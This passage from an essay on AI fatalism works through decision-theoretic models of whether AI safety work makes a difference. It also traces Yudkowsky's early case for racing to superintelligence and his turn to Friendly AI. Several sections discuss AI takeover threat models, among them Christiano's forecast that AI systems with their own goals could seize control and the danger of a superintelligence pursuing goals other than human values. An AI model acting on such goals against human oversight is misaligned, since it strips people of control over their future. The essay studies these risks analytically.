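| Restrictive | No other option is better on any assignment | Neither is permissible |
| Supervaluational | Definitely permissible only if the assignments agree | It is indeterminate whether either is permissible |

Greaves thinks the supervaluational rule best captures why such choices feel so uncomfortable. You could also compare options by how much you might regret them. None of her three rules requires the officials to keep the money, because the probability assignments differ as much over the value of keeping it as over the value of spending it. A fatalist therefore can't use cluelessness to show that doing nothing is the sensible default.

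You could also ignore the effects you're clueless about. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this common-sense idea into a formal theory. In one version, you set aside the individuals for whom you can't tell which option is better and decide on behalf of the rest. This would normally favour causes with quick and visible benefits, such as bed nets. But a commenter on the paper's forum version pointed out that AI might soon kill many of the people who receive the nets. If superintelligence is only a few years away, preventing a catastrophe is one of the nearer effects, so safety work can remain a candidate.

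*A case for ignoring unawareness* presents a pragmatic argument that we lose nothing by assuming DiGiovanni is wrong, because if he is right, we have no good reason to choose one action over another. DiGiovanni replies that we would still have other reasons, such as honesty and compassion, and might neglect them if we kept pursuing the good of the universe. This is a fair reply, but those other reasons also seem to favour preventing AI from killing the people around us.

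### How long a difference lasts

Vinge's remark that a singularity makes long-term thinking impractical suggests that a plan's effects might not last, which is a separate problem from not knowing whether they will be good or bad. A government could spend years carefully building institutions that a superintelligence then dismantles in a week.

Tarsney models this problem in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the far future. Tarsney considers plans that try to put the world into a better state in the hope that it will stay there. He assumes that events which wipe out the difference between this state and the alternative happen at a constant average rate *r*. In the simplest version, the better state is worth *v* more per year than the alternative, and the plan raises the probability of reaching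 it by *p*.

The chance that the difference has survived after *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*). Adding up the value of every future year gives

expected value = p × v × ∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) dt = p × v / r

The difference lasts 1/*r* years on average. If *r* is 10% a year, that's 10 years, and if *r* is 0.1%, it's 1,000 years, so the same plan is worth a hundred times as much. (Tarsney stops the sum when the Earth becomes uninhabitable, which makes no noticeable difference at these rates. He also starts the clock a thousand years from now, but the formula is the same if it starts when the plan takes effect.)

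Two kinds of events can erase a plan's long-run effect. Suppose a plan saves humanity from extinction. A later catastrophe could destroy humanity anyway, in which case the plan only delayed extinction. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken its place, so the plan was less necessary than it seemed. A plan has a lasting effect only if the good state it brings about would last and the bad state it prevents would have lasted too.

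Suppose the good outcome in the officials' example is worth $10 billion a year more than the bad one, and the testing programme raises the probability of the good outcome by 0.01 percentage points.

| Yearly rate *r* | Average duration | Chance of lasting 50 years | Value of the good outcome | Expected benefit of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 0.7% | $100 billion | $10 million |
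| 0.5% | 200 years | 78% | $2 trillion | $200 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 95% | $10 trillion | $1 billion |

The programme costs $200 million, so it breaks even at a rate of 0.5%. At 10% it is a waste of money.

The officials won't know *r*. Suppose they think it equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. They should average how long the difference would last at each rate, 10 years and 1,000 years, which gives 505 years. Averaging the rates instead would give about 5%, and a duration of only about 20 years. With a duration of 505 years, the programme's expected benefit is $505 million, which makes it well worth doing. About a one in five chance that the lower rate is correct would be enough to justify it. Tarsney likewise finds that a small probability of a very low *r* can be enough to make the case for longtermism.

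His own estimate of what a plan can achieve is much lower. He compares spending $1 million on reducing the risk of human extinction with spending it on public health in poor countries. He assumes that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys a proportional share of that effort. This makes *p* about two in a hundred trillion. If humanity stays on Earth, the extinction work is then the better use of the money only if *r* is below about 0.0000012% a year. With more generous guesses, in which *p* is one in ten billion and the future holds a hundred times as much value per year as the present, the threshold rises to 0.6%.

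If people eventually settle other stars, the value at stake grows over time, so even with the pessimistic *p* the extinction work has the higher expected value when *r* is below about 0.0135% a year. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism probably survives, but he worries that it may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. This is less of a problem for the officials' programme, since a 0.01-point change is small but not absurdly small. It would be a bigger problem if the officials could justify the programme only by counting trillions of people in distant galaxies.

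### Whether a singularity erases earlier choices or preserves them

Vinge's conclusion about long-term thinking is right if a singularity makes *r* much higher, so that whatever people arrange beforehand soon stops mattering. But if a singularity lowers *r* by locking in the state of the world at the time, planning before it is worth more than planning in any ordinary period. We can't infer whether a singularity would raise or lower *r* from the fact that the future after it is unpredictable.

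The evidence that later events erase the effects of earlier actions comes mostly from history. Tarsney notes that it's hard to find anyone who correctly predicted the effects of their actions centuries ahead. He also cites studies in which forecasts were less accurate over longer periods. This is evidence about foresight, and an effect can last for centuries without being foreseen. But planners who can't tell which changes will last will often pick ones that don't. Most of the threats to humanity that worry people today were unimaginable a hundred years ago, which suggests that new technology may keep producing events that undo earlier work. A superintelligence could also make earlier work unnecessary, for example by quickly finding a cure that human researchers had spent decades looking for.

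History is a weaker guide to a period in which humans no longer make the decisions. Human institutions change partly because people die and their successors want different things. A machine that can copy itself exactly might never be replaced by one with different goals. In his four categories, DiGiovanni assumes that the values of whoever is in charge could become permanent before civilization spreads into space, but he doesn't argue for this assumption. Researchers can get some evidence about it by testing whether the values they train into present AI systems survive further training.

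Extinction is the clearest case of lock-in. Tarsney thinks it safe to assume that a replacement for human civilization would appear at most once in a million years on average, so if a singularity kills everyone, the loss is close to permanent. How long humanity would last if it survived the singularity is uncertain. Tarsney is fairly confident that the long-run risk would be below 1% a year, which implies an average survival time of at least 100 years, but he says the risk could be far lower. He considers speculative the popular idea that we live in a "time of perils" and that the danger will fall once people have spread to other planets, because settling other planets would protect people well against asteroids but poorly against superintelligence.

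The rate *r* also depends on what the plan is meant to change. Tarsney suspects that it is higher for reforms of institutions and values than for survival, because later generations can undo a reform, or introduce it themselves if we don't. A law that requires companies to test their AI systems probably wouldn't last long after a singularity, but it could still have a lasting effect if it changed which systems existed when the singularity happened.

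A low *r* doesn't help planners who are unsure whether they are doing good or harm, because *p* can be negative and the formula multiplies harm by 1/*r* as well. When the officials couldn't say whether their programme would raise or lower the chance of a good outcome by 0.02 points, it could do $20 million of good or harm if *r* is 10%, and $2 billion if *r* is 0.1%. If a singularity does lock things in, it becomes much more valuable to find out beforehand whether a safety programme speeds up AI development by more than it makes AI safer.

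## From an inevitable singularity to resignation

A plan with permanent effects is still pointless if the same thing would have happened without it. Fatalists think this is true of all AI safety work, because superintelligence is coming anyway and nobody can see past its arrival. In terms of the difference-making condition, they believe that *q* equals *p*.

### The Idle Argument

Philosophers were arguing about this kind of reasoning more than two thousand years ago. In *de Fato* (1914 edition), a treatise on fate from 44 BC, Cicero describes what is now called the Idle Argument, which concerns a sick person wondering whether to call a doctor.

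1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero remarks that anyone who accepted this argument would spend their whole life doing nothing. He also notes that the argument doesn't depend on fate, because the same conclusion follows if it has always been true, or always been false, that you will recover. The AI version replaces recovery with a good future after the singularity, and the doctor with safety research.

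The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate, so he had to accept line 3. He attacked the words "whether or not" in the first two lines. He allowed that some events are fixed regardless of what anyone does, such as Socrates' death on a certain day. But Laius can't be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with a woman, and Milo can't be fated to compete at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Such outcomes are fated only together with the actions that bring them about. Your recovery may be like this too. If so, you are also fated to call the doctor, and you get better because you called.

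This mistake is easy to make because "you will recover" sounds a lot like "you will recover whatever you do". Suppose your doctor predicts that you'll recover, partly because she knows you always take your pills. She may well be right, but you would be foolish to stop taking them because of her prediction.

Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, argued instead that if earlier causes settle everything, then nothing is in our power. Since some things plainly are in our power, he concluded that earlier causes don't settle everything. This is a serious problem for Chrysippus, but you don't have to solve it before deciding whether to call a doctor. Even if earlier causes settled your choice long ago, you don't yet know what you will choose, and sick people who get treatment still do better than those who don't.

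### What an inevitable arrival leaves open

Even if competition makes superintelligence inevitable, as Vinge thought, it would arrive because engineers build it, investors pay for it and governments let them. Socrates' death on his appointed day, by contrast, was supposed to happen whatever anyone did. Anyone who forecasts that superintelligence will come "anyway" is already assuming that most of these people will carry on.

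Suppose superintelligence is certain to exist by 2040. That would still leave open which superintelligence it will be, when before 2040 it will arrive, and what rules its developers will have to follow. To use invented numbers, suppose that without a law on testing, a company would release the first such system in 2030, with a 50% chance that things go well. With the law, a different company would release a different system in 2032, with a 55% chance. Superintelligence arrives in both cases, but the law raises the chance of a good outcome by five percentage points.

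The fatalist's other premise, that nobody can see past the singularity, is about what we know. Our efforts could affect that period even if nobody can foresee how, though as Lenman and Greaves showed, it's hard to know what to do about effects we can't foresee. The premise is also hard to reconcile with despair. Someone who is sure that the singularity will kill everyone is making a definite prediction about a period they say nobody can predict. And if they know nothing about that period, they don't know that our efforts will fail to affect it.

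These objections are simple, but discussions of the singularity often end before anyone raises them. In 1998, Anders Sandberg complained that many discussions stopped when somebody said that we can't predict anything about the world after the singularity. He compared this to religious believers saying that something is the will of God. He was most worried about the version of the idea in which people turn into something completely different and unknowable, because it was so overwhelming. He thought it promoted "a feeling of helplessness" in many people, who saw the event as all-powerful and inevitable. Hanson agreed, and added that Vinge's fans regularly scolded people for trying to analyse what came next. Nielsen's Defeatist Hypothesis describes a similar way of giving up.

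Sandberg was reporting his impression of these conversations and had no data. His complaint is about two separate things, that people stop thinking about the world after the singularity and that they feel helpless. Someone who expects that world to be wonderful, for instance, can stop thinking about it without feeling helpless.

### Fatalists, pessimists and passive optimists

It helps to ask people how likely a good outcome is if nobody makes a special effort, and how much making one would change that likelihood.

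| Attitude | Chance of a good outcome without effort | What effort would change |
|---|---|---|
| Fatalism | Usually low, but could be anything | Nothing |
| Pessimism that still acts | Low | Something, perhaps very little |
| Passive optimism | High | Little or nothing |

Passive optimists think that a superintelligence will sort everything out. They have more in common with fatalists than with active pessimists, because they also see no need to do anything. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, seems to have held a mild version of this view for most of his life. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton admitted he and his colleagues had always assumed it would be good if neural networks became smarter than people. He now says that being intelligent is very different from "wanting what we want", and that we don't know how to control a superintelligence.

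Bostrom had made the same point in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, although he couldn't see why anyone would choose to build one. A passive optimist has to explain why nobody will build something like it by accident, even if nobody works to prevent it.

Yudkowsky's post of 1 April 2022 is the best-known example of pessimism that still leads to action, though it looks fatalistic at first. In it, he announced that his institute, MIRI, had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". The title was partly an April Fools' joke, but he did think humanity was very likely doomed, because alignment was extremely hard and nobody had a plan that could plausibly work.

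He then told his readers to keep trying. He defined dignity in terms of humanity's chance of survival, so that an action has more dignity the more it raises the log odds of surviving:

log odds = log₂( p / (1 − p) )

Here *p* is the probability of survival. Raising *p* from 1% to 2% adds about one unit, as does raising it from 50% to 67%. Someone who thinks we have almost no chance can use this scale to see that their work achieves something, even if they never expect to win.

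The log-odds scale is useful for motivation but doesn't measure how much good you do. By the difference-making condition, going from 50% to 67% is worth 17 times as much as going from 1% to 2%. The choice of scale would matter if you were choosing between AI and some other danger that humanity was more likely to survive, but it doesn't matter if you are choosing between ways to raise the same *p*, since whichever raises the probability most also raises the log odds most.

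Yudkowsky also thought that when desperate people notice that we are all dead unless some convenient assumption is true, they tend to assume it and plan on that basis. He warned readers against this, arguing that good surprises do happen, but rarely the exact one people were counting on, and that someone who has stopped looking at the real situation won't be able to use the others. He was just as worried that despair would push people into unethical acts that wouldn't even work.

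*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the pessimism and the goal for the sake of argument but calls the framing "demotivating and depressing". In the title, "outs" is a card-game term for cards that could still win you the hand. One commenter said that the post had helped convince them to try to solve alignment themselves, while another expected it to discourage some people badly.

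MIRI also changed its plans rather than giving up. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) reported that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. It therefore made public communication and policy its top priority.

### Christiano's forecast

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto that were nearly as grim. Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he opened by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge of the world, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be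 as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

He thought the odds were "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped governments would sharply slow development, which would lower the risk, though it would still be "exceptionally high". In a podcast interview published the following week (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers moved as fast as possible without precautions.

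All of these figures depend on what people do, so they are closer to Chrysippus's reply than to the Idle Argument. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano wants developers to slow down immediately and stop training bigger models until they have the means to slow down later. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent thieves from stealing the results, which might take six to twelve months.

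Reducing a risk can be well worthwhile even if the risk stays very high. If a slowdown cut the three-year risk from 50% to 40%, the world would still be in terrible danger, but the slowdown would do a thousand times as much good as the officials' testing programme, which reduces the risk by 0.01 percentage points.

Christiano did worry about one kind of fatalism, which he found among AI developers. Gibbs reports that he thinks the attitude of "if I don't do this, someone else will" keeps companies going even when they recognise the problems. Each company treats the arrival of dangerous AI as something it can't affect, and then helps to bring it about. Some people go further and treat inevitability as a reason to hurry. But Christiano also thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, which suggests that the arrival of dangerous AI is not inevitable.

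### Whether frightening forecasts make people give up

Forecasts like these could still do harm if they made the public passive. One theory of when this happens is the Extended Parallel Process Model, which The Right Questions (2026) describes as one of the most replicated frameworks in health communication. It predicts that people who hear about a serious threat will try to deal with the danger if they think they can do something effective. If they think they can't, they will deal with their fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject or denying the problem.

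It's unclear how well this carries over to AI. A smoker who sees a frightening photograph of a lung knows to quit, but most people who hear that AI may take over have no idea what they personally could do. If the theory is right, AI warnings should be unusually likely to backfire.

The most relevant experiment doesn't show this resignation. Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups read a frightening, hopeful or mixed article about catastrophic AI risk, and the fourth was a control group. The frightening article raised estimates of the risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group.

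Readers of the frightening article supported a six-month pause in AI development more than any other group, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fear made people passive. Readers of the frightening article and readers of the hopeful one were also more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and start conversations about the risks, though these effects were small. Support for regulation was highest among those who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles weren't statistically significant. These readers seem to have supported regulation more partly because they were more convinced it would work, which fits the theory.

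This is only one study, and Johanna acknowledges weaknesses such as testing too many things without clear hypotheses. It used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. People also often don't start the conversations they say they intend to start.

Warnings about extinction seem to mobilise people less than warnings about other things. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children did best. One explanation it offers is that people avoid thinking about death. But a less effective message isn't necessarily worse than silence, so this isn't evidence that talk of extinction makes people resigned.

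Most other research measures concern, and high concern is easy to misread as despair. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk in which Soares argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority also rose, from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

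The audience was self-selected, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. But the wording of the question matters more here, because respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Someone who answered 70% might think that the risk would fall to 5% if governments stepped in, or that it would still be 70%. Only the second view is fatalistic, and the survey doesn't distinguish between the two. Agreeing that something should be a priority doesn't show whether someone is a fatalist either, because a person can think that governments ought to act and still be certain that it won't help.

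*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, which according to the University of Zurich involved more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about present problems such as disinformation. The headlines about catastrophe didn't distract people from the present problems. This is good evidence against a common criticism of people who warn about extinction, but people can worry about both kinds of risk and still feel helpless about them.

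A survey about resignation would have to ask people to estimate the risk twice, once assuming AI companies carry on as they are and once assuming governments act, and compare the answers. Johanna's question about whether regulation would be effective comes closest to this. It would also be worth comparing people who are told that superintelligence is inevitable with people who are told that it is equally dangerous but avoidable. Sandberg thought that helplessness came from seeing the singularity as inevitable and all-powerful, and warnings can be very frightening without describing it that way.

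### When your own share is tiny

A related but more reasonable view than fatalism is that humanity as a whole can change the outcome, but your own influence is too small to make acting worthwhile. In this case, *q* is greater than *p*, but not by enough.

Suppose an engineer would give up $50,000 a year, or $500,000 in total, by leaving her job to work on AI safety for ten years. If a good outcome is worth $10 trillion more than a bad one, as before, she breaks even by raising the chance of a good outcome by one in 20 million. Suppose also that ten thousand people doing such work would together raise that chance by one percentage point. The average contribution per person is then one in a million, which is worth $10 million, or twenty times what she gives up.

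That calculation counts the benefit to everyone. If she cares only about herself and values her own life at $10 million, a one-in-a-million improvement in her chance of surviving is worth $10 to her, far less than the $500,000 she would give up. So the fatalist's advice is right for a purely selfish person, even though the reasoning behind it is wrong. Pollution and national defence pose the same problem, and the usual solution is to make everybody pay. If ten thousand people each gave up $500,000, the total would be $5 billion, or about $15 per American. Even a selfish voter should gladly pay $15 to cut her own risk of death by a percentage point.

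Some efforts work only if enough people join in, so any one person will almost certainly achieve nothing. Christiano's pause might be one of them. Suppose it would lower the risk by two percentage points, and one employee who supports it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of tipping the decision. The expected value of her support is still $2 million. She would probably conclude afterwards that it had made no difference, and she would probably be right, but that wouldn't make it a mistake.

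The engineer shouldn't assume that her share equals the average. If the most useful jobs are already taken, the next person to join might achieve a hundredth as much as the average one, which would be worth $100,000, and she should stay where she is. Her decision depends on whether the chance is one in a million or one in a hundred million, and in practice nobody can measure the difference. She might also do harm by speeding up AI development, and when the expected effect is this small, it is easy to mistake a harmful one for a helpful one.

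A small probability is more trustworthy when it's small because many people share the work than when it's small because the plan is far-fetched. With shared work, we have decent evidence that laws and research programmes can change how a technology turns out, and we can divide that effect among the contributors. An example of a far-fetched plan comes from a reader of Yudkowsky's post, who imagined someone devoting their life to building a time machine because it would be immensely valuable. They grow more pessimistic over the years but can't bring themselves to stop because the stakes are too high. That person should give up on the time machine and perhaps, as the reader suggested, try to invent flying cars instead.

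## How early singularitarians moved from speed to Friendly AI

In the late 1990s, a small group of people on internet mailing lists took Vinge's idea as seriously as fatalists did, but concluded that they should act. They called themselves singularitarians, meaning people who wanted technology to create greater-than-human intelligence and worked to make that happen. The best known was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now thinks superintelligence will very probably kill everyone but at the time wanted it as soon as possible. He argued that hurrying was the right choice even though nobody knew what a superintelligence would do.

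### Why the Powers would be ethical

Yudkowsky had claimed that the "Powers", a word from Vinge's fiction for superintelligences, would be ethical. In December 1996, when he was 17, he gave his reasons in *Re: Singularity-worship* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a reply to someone who couldn't see how he was so sure of himself.

Most of our goals serve other goals. You cross the room to get a tissue, and you want the tissue to stop an itch. If you keep asking why, you end up at goals that evolution or your upbringing gave you, and these don't justify themselves. Yudkowsky thought that a mind that questioned all its goals would look for one that justified itself. He called this goal the Meaning of Life and expected it to be the same for every mind. He hadn't found it, so he adopted an interim goal, "Find the Meaning via Singularity", which he thought a superintelligence would also find reasonable.

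He did make the Power's ethics conditional, "depending on the ability" of such a Meaning to override its built-in goals. This is a very large condition, but he used it only to argue against giving machines anything like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, since built-in rules might stop them from acting on the Meaning once they found it. A few sentences later he dropped the condition and concluded that the Powers "will be ethical and they won't knock us off". He had therefore considered choosing a machine's goals in advance, which is now a large part of AI safety, and rejected it as dangerous.

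By September 1998 Yudkowsky was less sure that humans would survive. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he still expected the Powers to be ethical, but he thought they might take people apart for spare atoms because it was efficient. He added that his commitment was "fairly unaffected" by whether the probabilities of such things were 0% or 90%, because his aim was to have the right thing done, whatever it turned out to be, even if that meant a superintelligence killing everyone.

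### The expected-utility argument

That December a reader named Alejandro Dubrovsky asked him for the chain of logic behind all this. In his reply, Yudkowsky (1998) assumed that moral questions have real answers, independent of anyone's opinion, and that nobody yet knows them. He then argued roughly as follows:

1. Start with no goals or values at all.
2. Either at least one goal has value or none does. If none does, every choice is worth zero, so this possibility makes no difference to any decision. You can therefore act as if something has value, without having shown that it does.
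3. Nobody knows what that valuable thing is, but a superintelligence could find out, and it would then do what is right. So creating a superintelligence has positive value.

To put this in symbols, let *m* be the probability that life has meaning, and let *V* be the value of having a superintelligence pursue it. Set the value of carrying on without a superintelligence at zero. Building one is then worth

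m × V + (1 − m) × 0 = mV

which is better than zero even if *m* is only 1%. This part of the argument works. Doubts about whether life has meaning change how much building is worth, but they can't make it the worse option. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky gave the possibility that life is meaningless a "moderate probability" and expected a superintelligence that became certain of it to fall inactive. He said he didn't worry about this, because it cancelled out of any calculation about where to put one's effort.

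The mistake is in step 3, which leaves out the possibility that life has meaning and the machine pursues something else.

| Case | Value of building | Value of not building |
|---|---|---|
| Life has no meaning | 0 | 0 |
| Life has meaning and the machine pursues it | +V | 0 |
| Life has meaning and the machine pursues something else | −V | 0 |

Let *q* be the probability that the machine pursues what is valuable, given that something is. Building is now worth

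m × (qV − (1 − q)V) = m(2q − 1)V

This is positive only if *q* is greater than one half. At *q* = 0.9, building is worth 0.8*mV*, and at *q* = 0.4 it is worth −0.2*mV*. If failure would be twice as bad as success would be good, the threshold for *q* rises to two thirds.

Yudkowsky never gave *q* a number, but his argument works as stated only if *q* is 1. In the 1998 post, he supported this by saying he didn't see "anything else for a superintelligence to do". Other people did, including Bostrom, whose comment on Vinge included the example of a superintelligence that makes park benches. *Singularity Analysis* was partly a reply to Bostrom.

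In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky reconstructed and criticized the argument, attributing it to his earlier self, "Eliezer1997". He remembered how he used to answer people who said that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. Either they thought this was right, in which case it should happen, or they thought nothing was right, in which case they had no grounds to object. This reply overlooks the possibility that killing everyone would be wrong and the superintelligence would do it anyway. He thought he had missed this because he imagined rightness as a force that would compel any mind that understood it.

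He warned readers not to trust this reconstruction fully, since memory is fallible and he couldn't bear to reread his old writing. Its account of the cancelling step closely matches the 1998 posts. He also remembered failing to state his assumption that whatever compels a mind to act is the same as what humans call right. In 1998 he had said that a superintelligence would do what's right, but he hadn't explained why knowing what's right would make it do so.

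### What the argument took from the event horizon

Yudkowsky expected an unpredictable future to be good because he thought the gap in intelligence that stops us from predicting a superintelligence also makes it a better judge of what matters. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), he quoted Vinge on the world passing "beyond our understanding" and asked whether a Neanderthal could have understood a Cro-Magnon, or whether Socrates could have predicted the 1800s. He reasoned that if earlier minds would have got the big questions wrong, we probably do too, so we should trust greater intelligence.

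But this relies on the prediction that a superintelligence will act on its better judgement. Someone who accepted the strong event horizon claim couldn't make that prediction. They would have no more reason to expect the machine to pursue what is valuable than to work against it. If they therefore set *q* at one half, building the machine would be no better or worse than not building it. Yudkowsky could favour hurrying only because he was sure that a superintelligence would pursue what is valuable.

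### Racing nanotechnology

Yudkowsky also had a more practical reason to hurry. He expected engineers to develop molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, and people to use it for weapons that could destroy all life on Earth. *The Plan to Singularity* (1 January 2000) proposed building a seed AI first, with a target date of 2010 and preferably 2005. He considered these dates the probable deadline for beating "other, more destructive technologies", not the most likely dates. His announcement, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), gave the 2010 date on the assumption that work started soon.

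The plan was to copy the growth of the Web. Volunteers would write an open-source AI architecture, which companies would first use to debug software and make programming cheaper. The companies' money and ideas would improve the architecture until someone could use it for a seed AI. A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would pay for the prototype and the final project. If politicians passed laws that obstructed the work, it could move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

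The *Principles* rejects the seemingly simpler solution of slowing down nanotechnology. It argues that bans in democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists, and that a law against nanotechnology would soon lead to laws against AI. For every person who loves AI and fears nanotechnology, there is probably another who feels the reverse, and the two groups would spend their time sabotaging each other. Yudkowsky also thought that delay would condemn many living people to die of old age, and mentioned that he would like his four grandparents, who were all living, to stay alive.

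The nanotechnology deadline makes the case for building much stronger. Suppose that without a superintelligence there is a probability *d* of a war as bad as a failed superintelligence. (We can leave out *m*, since it doesn't affect which option is better.) Not building is then worth −*dV* instead of zero, and building is better if

q > (1 − d) / 2

At *d* = 0.9, *q* only has to be above 5%. So Yudkowsky could have noticed the missing case and still wanted to build.

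But this compares building with never building. He could also have waited and used the time to make success more likely. Let *q*′ be the probability of success after the wait, and let *d* now be the probability of a war during it. Waiting is better if

(1 − d) × q′ > q

If ten years of safety research would raise the probability of success, *q*, from 30% to 50%, waiting is better as long as the risk of war in those ten years is below 40%. But if success is already certain, research can't improve on it and waiting only adds risk. The assumption that *q* was 1 therefore seemed to justify both building AI and hurrying to do it.

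Yudkowsky also misjudged the danger from nanotechnology. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel points out that in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed it would arrive "no later than 2010" and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, Yudkowsky's institute thought its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel takes this as evidence that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic and overconfident forecasts, and argues that people shouldn't give his present forecasts of doom special weight.

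Garfinkel admits that he cherry-picked the examples and that Yudkowsky was only about 20 at the time. Yudkowsky's defenders add that the 2001 forecast was presented as only a guess that depended on funding, and that he has disowned everything he wrote up to that year. These are reasonable points about how far to trust him now, but they don't support the original case for speed, which depended on *d* being high. Garfinkel also notes that Yudkowsky's writing about his early mistakes focuses mostly on why he was slow to see the danger of AI. This seems right, since *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* mentions nanoweapons only in passing, as a reason he had for not slowing down.

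### Friendly AI as a contingency plan

According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. Its tax forms listed its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for a self-improving AI built to stay beneficial to humans. Charities file these forms after the year they cover, so the wording doesn't prove that Friendliness was part of the plan at the founding.

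By September, Yudkowsky had marked large parts of *The Plan to Singularity* as obsolete, and the institute no longer planned to develop its AI as open source. In a note added to the plan, he attributed the changes largely to a better understanding of seed AI, which suggested that a small private team might manage with fewer resources. The note doesn't mention danger, though keeping the design private might look like a safety measure today.

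In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), Yudkowsky traces Friendly AI to 2000, when he wondered whether some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He first reasoned that if nothing was right, respecting their wishes wasn't right either. Then he realised that these people had a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wishes, which could cause delays if life did have meaning. He also thought it would be wrong to take money from Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and would presumably prefer not to die, for a project Atkins might regret. So Yudkowsky began to work out a fallback morality that programmers could build into the AI.

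This small repair to the argument invalidated the step that had worked. He had counted only objective value, so if life had no meaning, the value was zero whether or not anyone built the machine, and that case cancelled out. But if Atkins's wish to stay alive has value even then, a machine that kills him makes building worse than not building, and the case no longer cancels out.

The surviving text of the *Principles*, which Yudkowsky revised in April 2001, shows him partway through the move from prioritizing speed to Friendly AI. He still thought it "probably true" that a superintelligence would be highly ethical, but he now listed as "unknown" whether this would mean kindness and love. He wrote that things had become more complicated "with the invention of Friendly AI", but he still held that humanity's best chance of survival was to create the singularity "as fast as possible".

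Two months later the institute published Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a nearly book-length document on how to design a benevolent AI. Yudkowsky ruled out any method that relied on the machine being limited or believing something false, because such methods would fail as the machine improved. He wrote that a perfect Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if one of its programmers had misunderstood what that was, and a truly perfect one would do so even if all of them had.

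He also wrote that failure could have negative consequences as large as the positive consequences of success. The 1998 argument had left out this possibility. The statement does not fit well with his later memory that in 2001 he saw Friendly AI as something you should do just to be sure. He may have acknowledged the danger without quite believing in it, which is his own explanation. But anyone who read only the 2008 posts would underestimate how clearly he had described the danger in 2001.

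### Why the institute still wanted to start coding

Friendly AI changed what the institute wanted to build, but the institute was no less eager to start. The contents page of *Creating Friendly AI* labels regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) as negative policies. In July 2001, a month after publishing the paper, the institute formally began developing Flare, a programming language meant to help create the AI. It cancelled the project in 2003.

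Yudkowsky still expected a nanotechnology deadline and still had his old arguments against letting governments control technology. He had also changed his mind in small steps, and after each one he could find a new justification for his existing plan. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he adds a less flattering reason for keeping it. Researchers lose status if they say they aren't ready to write code, because funders and colleagues want to see a program, or at least someone who will start on one as soon as they have money. He says he had absorbed this attitude.

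Most of all, he says, he didn't feel that failure could really happen. He compares himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents kill people but doesn't wear a seat belt. In terms of the calculation, he had found a way to raise *q* but hadn't accepted how low it might be to begin with, so he still saw little benefit in a long wait.

### Machines that could serve any goal

The idea that changed Yudkowsky's mind came partly from a science fiction story he was trying to write. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he explains that he had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which designs animals without thinking. The story added a third case, an imaginary physical effect that brought about a chosen outcome by constraining the events leading up to it. All three push the future into a narrow range of possibilities, and he called anything that does this an optimization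 process.

Natural selection and the device in the story have no sense of right and wrong, but they still steer events towards particular results. A machine could do the same with a model of which actions lead to which outcomes and a function that ranks the outcomes. With a different ranking, the same machinery would steer towards a different future, and no part of its process involves searching for the Meaning of Life.

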